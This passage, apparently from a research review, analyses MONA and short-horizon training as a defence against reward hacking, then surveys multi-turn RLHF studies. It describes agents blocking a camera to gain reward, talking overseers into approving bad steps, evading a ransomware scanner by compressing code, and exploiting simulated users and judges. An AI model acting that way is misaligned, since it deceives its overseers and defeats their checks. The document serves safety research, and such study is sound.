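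The observed reward is +1 for each box in the hole and −0.01 for each step. The ground-truth reward is +1 for the first box and −1 for any further box, with the same charge per step. Suppose that the honest solution takes 8 steps and the cheating one takes 20:

| Behaviour | Observed reward | Ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|
| One box in 8 steps | 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 | 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 |
| Camera blocked, two boxes in 20 steps | 2 − 0.20 = 1.80 | 1 − 1 − 0.20 = −0.20 |

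If ordinary reinforcement learning finds the cheating solution and MONA finds the honest one, MONA scores 0.88 lower on observed reward and 1.12 higher on ground-truth reward.

Farquhar and colleagues simulated an overseer by working out the best behaviour under the ground-truth reward and calculating how much reward it would still earn from each position. They used this value as the approval, and could make the overseer less reliable by adding random noise to the approval.

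Value iteration determined the agents' behaviour by working backwards from the end of the horizon to find the best action in each position. One round gives a horizon of one step, as in MONA, and fifty rounds cover the whole episode, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

### From failure to hacking

The same example shows how the horizon changes the agent's behaviour. Assume that approval stands in for all the reward beyond the horizon:

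| Horizon | Without approval | With perfect approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 steps | Fails | One box |
| 8 to 19 steps | One box | One box |
| 20 steps or more | Blocks the camera | Blocks the camera |

Without approval, a plan of up to seven steps contains only step penalties, so no direction is better than any other. A plan needs eight steps to include the +1 for the first box and 20 steps to include the +1 for the second as well.

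With perfect approval, an agent with a short planning horizon can still find the honest solution. A step towards that solution carries a penalty of 0.01 and leads to a position worth 0.93, for a total of 0.92. A step in the wrong direction carries the same penalty but leads to a position worth 0.91, for a total of 0.90. The agent only has to compare these two totals to choose the right step. Blocking the camera is a detour from the honest solution, so it also scores lower.

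The approval values of a good step and a bad one differ by 0.02, so noise easily hides the difference. If each value carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.9, one of the levels that Farquhar and colleagues tested, the good step gets the higher value only about 50.6% of the time. The agent then needs a planning horizon long enough to include the real +1.

In the actual puzzle, Farquhar and colleagues found the same progression from failure to intended behaviour to hacking as the horizon grew. With more noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon that gave strong performance without any hacking. But they knew the ground-truth reward, so they could see where hacking began. A developer who can't detect hacking would have to guess how far to extend the horizon.

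Without any approval, the agent again needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than it did with very noisy approval. This is probably because noise sometimes gives a high value to a position where a box happens to block the camera.

How long the horizon can safely be also depends on how hard it is to cheat. In another version of the puzzle, the agent needed one, two or three of four semi-translucent boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without the agent hacking. In a real task nobody knows how many steps the easiest hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate.

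With a neural network trained by PPO, MONA again learned the intended behaviour, while ordinary training learned to block the camera. When MONA training started from an agent that always cheated, the agent unlearned the cheating in about as many steps as MONA had needed to learn the task from scratch. MONA can therefore remove a hack that an agent already uses, as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

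### A learned overseer

No real overseer has the exact values that Farquhar and colleagues used. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a March 2026 paper by the independent researcher Nathan Heath that has not gone through peer review, replaces them with approval learned from examples:

| Training | Intended behaviour | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
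| MONA with perfect approval | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 11.9% | 0.0% |

The top two rows come from results that Google DeepMind released with its code, and only the bottom row comes from a new run. Heath checked the released files but did not repeat the full PPO training.

Heath's learned overseer consists of two simple classifiers. One estimates the probability that a step belongs to an episode of intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belongs to an episode of hacking. The approval is the first probability minus the second, so a step with estimates of 0.6 and 0.1 gets an approval of 0.5. In the best run, Heath also calibrated the estimates, adjusting them to match observed frequencies more closely.

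Intended behaviour was 88 percentage points lower with learned approval than with perfect approval, but Heath attributes this to under-optimization, meaning that training stopped before the agent had learned the task. The run lasted 1,536 steps, or about 31 full-length episodes of 50 steps each, compared with about a million steps, or 20,000 such episodes, in DeepMind's experiment. The agent's average ground-truth reward was −0.363, not far from the −0.50 it would get by wandering until time ran out.

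The lack of hacking is weak evidence of safety because blocking the camera and scoring twice takes more skill than scoring once, which this agent usually couldn't do. Heath acknowledges that longer training might restore the capability or bring back the hacking, and warns that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach anything. He ran most settings only once, and his main comparison uses only DeepMind's long run for perfect approval. Training with perfect approval for the same 1,536 steps would help separate the effect of the overseer from that of the short run.

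Another limitation of the learned overseer as a test of MONA is that someone must already be able to label episodes as hacking to train its second classifier. MONA's main attraction is that it should work when the overseer can't identify hacking.

### Why perfect approval costs nothing

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval is perfect. Let r(s, a) be the immediate reward for action a in situation s, and let V*(s′) be the most that any policy can expect to earn from the next situation, s′. Approval is perfect if it equals the expected value of V*(s′). MONA then chooses the action that maximises

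r(s, a) + E[V*(s′)].

The proof works backwards from the end of the task:

1. At the last step nothing follows, so the action with the highest immediate reward is the best one, and MONA chooses it.
2. One step earlier, the most an action can lead to is its immediate reward plus the best result still available at the last step. Perfect approval supplies exactly that second amount, so MONA again chooses the best action.
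3. The same argument applies to the step before that, and so on back to the start.

"Best" here means best according to the reward that the approval predicts. If the overseer in Camera Dropbox had perfectly predicted the observed reward, blocking the camera would have been worth 1.80 in the example, and MONA would have learned to do it. MONA avoided this in the experiment because the approval came from the ground-truth reward.

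A second theorem covers an overseer who is good but not perfect. Let π be an expert's policy and V_π(s) the reward that the expert expects to earn from situation s. If the approval is the expected value of V_π(s′), MONA chooses the action that would be best if the expert took over immediately afterwards. The expert's own action is one of the options, so

r(s, a) + E[V_π(s′)] ≥ V_π(s).

Letting MONA choose one action and the expert choose the rest is therefore at least as good as letting the expert choose them all. The same is true at s′, so MONA can also choose the next action without lowering the expected total. If we repeat this through the last step, MONA chooses every action and the expected total is still at least as high as the expert's.

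MONA should therefore do at least as well as perfect imitation of the expert, measured by the reward in the theorem. It can do better because recognising a good position is often easier than finding the move that leads there.

Both proofs assume exact approval. The same steps give a rough limit on the damage from errors, although Farquhar and colleagues don't state one. If each approval is off by at most e, MONA can choose an action that is worse than the best one by up to 2e, because it may underrate the best action and overrate another. Over H steps the loss is at most

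2eH.

With 50 steps and approval errors of 0.01, this worst case is a loss of 1, the whole reward for a box. The errors would usually not all point in the same harmful direction, but the formula shows why small approval errors matter more in long tasks.

### When looking further ahead does worse

A longer horizon usually earns more reward, but Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample. The agent makes one choice, up or down, and then collects three rewards. These rewards would produce the totals in their example:

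| Choice | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | +1 | −10 | +100 | 91 |
| Down | −1 | +10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent with a one-step horizon compares +1 for going up with −1 for going down, so it goes up and earns 91 in total. With a two-step horizon, it compares −9 for going up with +9 for going down, so it goes down and earns −91. Extending the horizon partway can therefore make performance worse, and only an agent that plans over all three steps is sure to find the better path.

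An agent can start a hack by accident. If a step that looks good in the short run also happens to block the camera, the rest of the hack may fit within a horizon that was too short for the whole plan. Farquhar and colleagues therefore can't prove that a given horizon rules out hacks above a certain length. They think such accidents are much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks.

When the planning horizon is longer than one step, rewards beyond it can still influence behaviour indirectly. With a five-step horizon, behaviour at the first step is trained on the reward at step five, but behaviour at step five also depends on rewards several steps later. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be more benign than ordinary training, though hard to predict.

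### Move 37 and other surprises

The guarantee that MONA will match an expert leaves room for a large loss compared with unrestricted training. A made-up game has three possible openings, and the table gives the chance of winning after each:

| Opening | If the expert finishes the game | With the best possible play |
|---|---|---|
| A, the expert's usual choice | 60% | 65% |
| B | 70% | 75% |
| C | 30% | 95% |

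An imitator plays A and wins 60% of its games. MONA plays B, because the expert would do better from there, and wins 70% to 75%. Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover C and win 95%. MONA's win rate is therefore 20 to 25 percentage points lower than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. None of this gap comes from ordinary reinforcement learning cheating, because winning is what the designer wants.

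Farquhar and colleagues write that Move 37, from AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, would be "difficult, if not impossible" to reach with MONA.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the move is a weaker example than it seems. In his interview with Lindner, he pointed out that Lee considered it for a long time and that the commentators seemed to understand it once they saw it. An amateur overseer would probably have rated it low, but a top player in 2016 might not have. Filan thinks some opening moves discovered by Go programs are better examples, because people could see no reason for them until they had played out perhaps ten more moves. Ten moves is a small part of a typical game of about 200, so an overseer with a little help looking ahead might have approved even those.

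Lindner agreed that a team of experts who debated a move might recognise its value, but he still expected some exceptionally good moves to be out of reach. The capability loss would then depend on how much time and assistance the overseer has. This makes good approval expensive, and Lindner thought collecting it would probably cost more than MONA saves through simpler training calculations.

### Letting outcomes into the approval

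An overseer can avoid missing good surprises by checking how things turn out, but the outcome also includes the results of successful cheating. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer judges a step | Main limitation or risk |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help if the overseer finished the task | Rejects plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
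| Predicts whether it would help if the AI finished the task | Rejects plans whose value the overseer can't see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without reporting that it comes from cheating |
| Finishes the task in a simulator or the real environment and looks at the score | The AI can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
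| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the AI finish the task for real | Recreates ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second design to be the right choice in many cases and treat the step scores in their main experiments as examples of it. In Camera Dropbox, an overseer using that design sees the agent push a box into the bottom row, can think of no reason why this would help, and gives the step low approval, even if the overseer has never thought about the camera. An overseer who waits for the end of the episode sees a score of 1.80 instead of 0.92 and approves the step that made the higher score possible.

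An overseer who can't predict outcomes won't approve either a hack or a brilliant move, because neither looks useful in advance. If the overseer has outcome information, both can be rewarded. The extra performance is real if the reward is accurate. Otherwise, some of it may be cheating, and a developer can't tell how much from the score alone.

The fourth design is the kind that brought back hacking in the loan task, where the agent learned to convey nationality to the frozen model through the tone of its summaries. A prediction market could fail the same way. If traders noticed the hidden signal, they would correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer might approve the summary without learning why.

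### Hacking the overseer's imagination

Richard Ngo questioned the safety benefit of short horizons in a 2020 post, *Arguments Against Myopic Training*. Filan put one of its examples to Lindner. In the example, an AI is writing a book, and the overseer judges the opening paragraph by imagining the finished book. If the book would be propaganda for AI, but the overseer expects to like it or expects it to sell, the overseer approves the paragraph. Even one-step training then rewards the start of a harmful long-term plan.

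Lindner accepted that such a policy could get the highest possible score under MONA, but he doubted that training would find it, because each small change in the AI's behaviour would have to earn more approval than the alternatives. The argument seemed to him to assume an AI that was already planning against its overseer.

Filan replied with a case that needs no such planning. In it, an AI that designs chemicals happens to make one that leaves people slightly woozy and content. The overseer imagines trying it, predicts that they would rate it well, and so approves it now. Training then favours slightly stronger versions. Lindner had no rebuttal to the story, but he saw it as a case where the future reward had unintentionally influenced the approval.

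Filan thought MONA fails when the overseer understands a plan only partly, foreseeing its high score but not the cheating behind it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the score won't approve the plan, and neither will one who foresees both. Lindner thought the partial case was less likely than the other two. But it may be common when an AI delegates work, because an overseer may correctly expect a new company or computer program to reach its target without knowing how.

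Ngo also shares Byrnes's concern that a model could develop long-term goals of its own despite myopic training. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes only the training incentive for multi-step hacks, so a model with such goals might still attempt those hacks.

### How large the loss might be in real work

Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on current systems except where even rare, hidden failures are unacceptable. Their example is an AI that learns to make money by sending ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code at first, but ordinary training against the scanner may teach the AI to compress the code to get it through. MONA gives the AI no reason to learn this unless compression looks useful to the overseer.

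Researchers disagree about how much MONA would reduce the performance of more capable systems. Byrnes expects a very large reduction, as his airplane example suggests. Lindner is more optimistic. He told Filan that he often reads a student's research proposal and recognises an excellent idea that he would not have had himself. He argued that an AI trained on that kind of judgment could become a much better researcher than its overseer, perhaps good enough to automate safety research.

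These views are partly compatible because they concern different kinds of decision. A research proposal comes with reasons that an expert can assess, while the question to the bolt supplier in Byrnes's example may make sense only to someone who has followed the whole project. Farquhar and colleagues would let the AI explain its step before the overseer judges it, which could help the overseer assess steps like that question. But they warn that this also gives the AI more opportunity to talk the overseer into approving a bad step.

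Filan was unsure how well MONA would work and wanted many more experiments. He suggested training a Go program with approval from another program that plays like a strong amateur, then measuring how far the new program surpasses it. Lindner liked the idea and thought a graduate student could do it, since open versions of AlphaGo exist. In Go, the measured reward is winning, which is exactly what the designer wants, so comparing the result with ordinary training would show how much real skill training with a short horizon loses.

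## Training on the next turn or on the whole task

Developers often train chat models one reply at a time, so conversation is a practical place to test short horizons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two replies to the same message, a reward model learns their preferences, and the chat model learns to write replies that score well. Training on whole conversations usually does better, but most experiments also give that method more information about how each reply turns out, so they tend to overstate how much a short horizon hurts performance. In one experiment, turn-by-turn training beat training on final results when the judge of each turn could see the correct solution.

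### Why a useful question can lose

Suppose a user asks for a wedding speech without saying how long it should be or how the speaker knows the couple. The model can write a speech immediately or ask about these details. In this made-up example, a rater scores each reply as it arrives:

| Opening reply | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a generic speech | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
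| Asks about the details | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

The generic speech scores 0.7 on the next turn and the question scores 0.4, so myopic training teaches the model to write the speech. Training on the whole conversation favours the question, which scores 2.1 compared with 1.7 for the speech.

A judge who looks ahead, as in MONA, can also correct the mistake without a longer horizon. The question scores 0.3 less now but gains 0.7 later, so a judge who foresees more than about 43% of the later gain will prefer it. Only the performance still missing with such a judge is lost to myopic optimization itself.

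Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, point out that a rater can't easily tell whether a clarifying question was worthwhile without seeing the user's response and what the chatbot does with it. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) addresses this by having annotators answer the question and see the model's next reply before choosing between responses. Models trained on these preferences answered factual questions better than models trained on ordinary single-reply preferences. *RLHS* (2025) tested three tasks where an AI advises a user. Models trained on feedback from evaluators who saw simulated consequences of the advice were more useful than models trained on immediate feedback.

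Both experiments concern what the judge knows, so they show how much capability is lost when the judge is myopic. Both also let outcomes influence the judgment, which risks reward hacking.

### CollabLLM and its baselines

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each reply by simulating what happens next. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and continues the conversation for up to w more turns. The reward for reply mⱼ is the average score of these simulated conversations:

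MR(mⱼ) = E[ R(conversation so far, mⱼ, next w turns) ],

where

R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity score.

The task score compares the result with a reference, λ sets the penalty for length, and a language model judges interactivity. Wu and colleagues used these rewards to train Llama-3.1-8B to edit documents, write code and solve hard math problems with a simulated user. Their baseline in the table is the same model without this training, prompted to ask follow-up questions:

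| Task | Task score, prompted | Task score, trained | Interactivity, prompted | Interactivity, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (text similarity) | 35.0 | 36.8 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Code (pass rate) | 11.0 | 13.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Math (accuracy) | 12.5 | 16.5 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

The reported 18.5% gain in task performance is the average of three relative gains, which correspond to 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. The 46.3% gain in interactivity is also an average of relative gains. Its math gain is calculated against the unprompted model, and using the prompted model as the baseline throughout would lower the average to about 44%. Neither figure measures the capability cost of next-turn training, because the baseline was not trained that way.

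A smaller experiment on the document task is a fairer comparison. Wu and colleagues trained some versions on immediate rewards, including one whose reward used the same measures of task performance, length and interactivity but no simulated turns. The versions trained with one to three simulated turns produced better documents, used fewer tokens and were more interactive.

One coding example shows why. The user wanted a function to split a text file into words. One reply supplied code with steps the user hadn't requested, and another asked what the user needed. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code, although it was wrong. The question scored much higher in the simulated conversations.

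Every version in this comparison gives each reply a single score, and the versions differ only in what information the judge has about the future. But playing the conversation out also credits the reply for later results, much as a longer horizon would. The experiment shows that information about the future is valuable, but it doesn't show whether a judge could supply that information by prediction alone.

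### When the judge is asked to look ahead

Lang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether foresight is enough. They trained small language models to play a teacher who helps a simulated student learn a topic, using preferences from a larger model, Gemini Ultra. They compared RLHF on whole conversations with two ways of training on single replies. In one, Gemini Ultra compared two replies by predicting their effect on the overall conversation. In the other, a model continued the conversation from each reply, and Gemini Ultra compared the endings.

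Whole-conversation training still did better. An automatic judge preferred the resulting model's conversations to those of the model trained with predictions 60.1% of the time, and to those of the model trained with simulated endings 59.2% of the time. The two single-reply methods nearly tied when compared directly, so seeing a simulated ending helped no more than predicting one.

Part of the remaining gap may come from outdated judgments. Lang and colleagues note that an estimate of how well the current model will finish a conversation becomes biased once training changes the model. A question may be useless while the model ignores the answer, then become useful once the model learns to use it. Whole-conversation training can pick up this change because it keeps testing the new model, while a fixed set of judgments still reflects the old one. Refreshing the single-reply judgments throughout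 training would help show how much of the gap is due to the horizon.

The gap was also larger with a larger model. With Gemini Ultra as the judge, whole-conversation training beat training on predictions in 54.8% of comparisons with a 770-million-parameter model and 82.0% with a 3-billion-parameter model. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. The whole-conversation method also had an advantage in the test because it was trained on Gemini Ultra's preferences about whole conversations, even though the judge for the single-reply method had been told to look ahead.

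### Training every reply or only the last

A common shortcut is to treat the earlier conversation as fixed text and train only the last reply. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, compared this with REFUEL, their method for training replies at every turn on the score of the finished conversation. They trained Llama-3-8B in conversations of up to five turns with a larger Llama model acting as the user. GPT-4 then compared the results with the original model's conversations on 500 test prompts. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model:

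| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last reply, existing conversations | 51.6% | 46.0% | 45.4% | 48.4% | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| Last reply, model's own conversations | 55.2% | 51.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| REFUEL, second round | 55.2% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

REFUEL's average is 9.9 points higher than the usual shortcut's, but 7.5 of those points come from training on the model's own conversations. In existing conversations, another model wrote the earlier replies, so the trained model doesn't learn to handle the situations its own replies create. A myopic method can also avoid this problem by training on the model's own conversations.

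The remaining capability cost is 2.4 points, but the short horizon doesn't explain all of it, because the last-reply method, unlike MONA, never trains the earlier replies directly. The cost also doesn't rise steadily with the number of turns. It is 0 at turn 1, 4.8 points at turn 4 and 0.8 points at turn 5. With 500 prompts, chance alone could move each percentage by about two points.

### A critic that knows the answer

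*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that has to find out what its user wants before writing a program. The agent gets a short description of a Python function and can talk to a simulated user for up to ten rounds. The simulated user has the reference code and answers questions about it but doesn't write code. The agent succeeds if its program passes all ten hidden tests.

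SWEET-RL first trains a critic, a model that scores each turn. The critic receives the reference code, which the agent never sees, and learns from pairs of conversations in which one ended better than the other. If A is the critic's score for a turn, its training loss is

−log σ( β ΣA(better conversation) − β ΣA(worse conversation) ),

where σ converts the difference into a probability and β sets the scale. The critic therefore learns turn scores whose totals predict which conversation ended better.

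The agent then trains on one turn at a time. It writes 16 replies, the critic ranks them, and training favours those in the top half over those in the bottom half. The agent's own training is myopic because it uses no later scores, although the critic has learned from outcomes.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Imitation of its successful conversations | 28.2% |
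| Preferences between whole conversations | 34.4% |
| Turn scores, critic without the reference code | 31.2% |
| Turn scores, critic with the reference code | 40.4% |

The turn-level method scored 6.0 points higher than training on whole-conversation results when its critic had the reference code, and 3.2 points lower when it didn't. The agent learns from single turns in both cases, so the difference comes from the quality of the critic's judgment. With a 70-billion-parameter agent, the gain with the reference code was 3.8 points.

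This result doesn't show that human approval would work as well. A person who knows the solution could recognise a question that uncovers a missing requirement, but nobody has a reference solution for a new problem. Zhou and colleagues also tried an ordinary language model, not trained on outcomes, as the judge. It too had the reference code, but it helped only a little when choosing among a fixed agent's replies, because length and formatting biased its judgments.

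The whole-conversation baseline was also weaker than full reinforcement learning. Both methods learned from a fixed set of 15,000 conversations, so neither agent could try a new strategy and learn from the result. With only 3,000 conversations, the turn-level method did worse than the whole-conversation one, because it needed more data to train a reliable critic.

### Changing only the horizon

A cleaner test of the horizon would keep the rewards the same and change only the discount factor γ. Few such tests exist for language models. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1 and researchers rarely explore other values.

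*ProCredit* (2026) includes one of these tests, on agents that work through tasks over many turns. Raising γ from 0.95 to 1 increased task completion by about 3 points for a 4-billion-parameter model, 10 points for a 9-billion-parameter model and 13 points for a 35-billion-parameter model. The judge was the same, so the shorter horizon reduced task completion, and the reduction was greater for larger models.

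Some of that lost capability comes from an unintended penalty on long solutions. With γ at 0.95, a turn gets 60% of the final reward if success comes 10 turns later but only 21% if it comes 30 turns later, so the agent learns to prefer short attempts even when a task needs a long one. With the lower γ, the 4-billion-parameter model's attempts were 9% shorter than with GRPO, and the 9-billion-parameter model's were 20% shorter. MONA wouldn't impose this penalty if its approval gave full credit to slow but useful steps.

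A very long horizon isn't always best either. *MICA* (2026) varied the balance between long-term and per-turn feedback in emotional-support conversations and found that a mixture worked best. Without the long-term part, conversations were shorter and results on one measure were more than three times as variable as with an equal mixture.

### What more turns change

The benefit of outcome training depends on how many turns the agent may use. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared outcome-trained agents with the models they started from. The trained agents' lead grew as the turn limit rose, and under tight limits it disappeared or reversed on some tasks.

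To find out why, they put both versions of a 4-billion-parameter model in identical situations and scored the next action each one took. On a coding task, the trained version did better in only 46.8% of situations. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the action, it did better in 67.3%. During training, the reward for the whole task rose by 0.331 while the average score of individual steps fell by 0.097. The trained version had mainly become better at recovering from errors, which only helps if it has turns left.

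A judge who scored each turn only on the immediate quality of its code would miss much of this improvement. Judging turns more accurately can help. On FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, Zhu and colleagues calculated the exact long-term value of every move and used it as a step reward, which made the agent more reliable, especially with few turns. They had no exact values for BFCL, a test of using software tools, and the finer-grained training methods they tried there performed about the same as training on final rewards.

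The number of turns matters less if most of them are routine. In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) define decision density ρ as the share of turns in which the choice of action affects the final result. Whole-task training gives every turn the same credit, so routine turns add noise. An accurate turn-level method gives them none. Under certain assumptions, the ratio of signal to noise is higher for the turn-level method by a factor proportional to

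1 / √ρ.

If 5 of 20 turns are decisive, ρ is 0.25. Adding 60 routine turns lowers ρ to 0.0625 and doubles the turn-level method's relative advantage. If a quarter of the 60 added turns are decisive instead, ρ stays at 0.25 and the formula predicts the same relative advantage as before, even though the task is four times as long.

Pernot and Retault confirmed this relationship in a toy environment, but it holds only while the turn-level estimates are accurate. Their turn-level method estimates each action's effect on the final result, so it isn't myopic. Accurate approval should reduce the noise in the same way, because it wouldn't favour any action over another in a routine turn. Long tasks can therefore make turn-level training more or less attractive, depending on whether the judge can recognise the few decisions that matter.

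### Gains from exploiting the simulation

Simulated users make these experiments affordable, but an agent can learn habits that work only on them. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents with one language model as the user and tested them with that model and a different one. The agents learned to exploit the training simulator while their real ability to complete tasks declined. Making the simulator's behaviour more varied reduced the problem.

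Automatic judges have similar weaknesses. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models got higher scores from a small language-model judge by writing very long replies, repeating dialogue and asking unnecessary clarifying questions. These tactics worked less well on a stronger judge. Whole-conversation training is supposed to improve how models use clarifying questions, so a higher interactivity score could mean that the model has learned when to ask or only that it asks more.

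CollabLLM seems to have learned partly to recognize ambiguous questions and partly to ask for clarification more often in general. Wu and colleagues tested the version trained on coding with ambiguous and unambiguous questions. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, while the original model did so on 16.3%. But it answered 72.3% of the unambiguous questions directly, down from 90.4% for the original.

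The choice of judge can reverse the sign of a capability cost. In another of Gao and colleagues' experiments, which took the user's questions from existing conversations, a model trained only on its own last replies scored 0.93 with the reward model, compared with 0.87 for REFUEL. But GPT-4 preferred it to the original model 70.4% of the time, compared with 79.6% for REFUEL. The capability cost of last-reply training is therefore −0.06 by the reward model's score and +9.2 percentage points by GPT-4's judgment. GPT-4 is also an automatic judge, so neither result is conclusive about which model people would find more useful.

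Wu and colleagues had 201 people write documents with CollabLLM, the original model or the prompted model. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and participants spent 10.4% less time than with the original model. At least some of the improvement therefore carried over from simulated users to real ones. But the study didn't include a version of the model trained on immediate rewards, so it can't show how much of the improvement required looking beyond the next reply.
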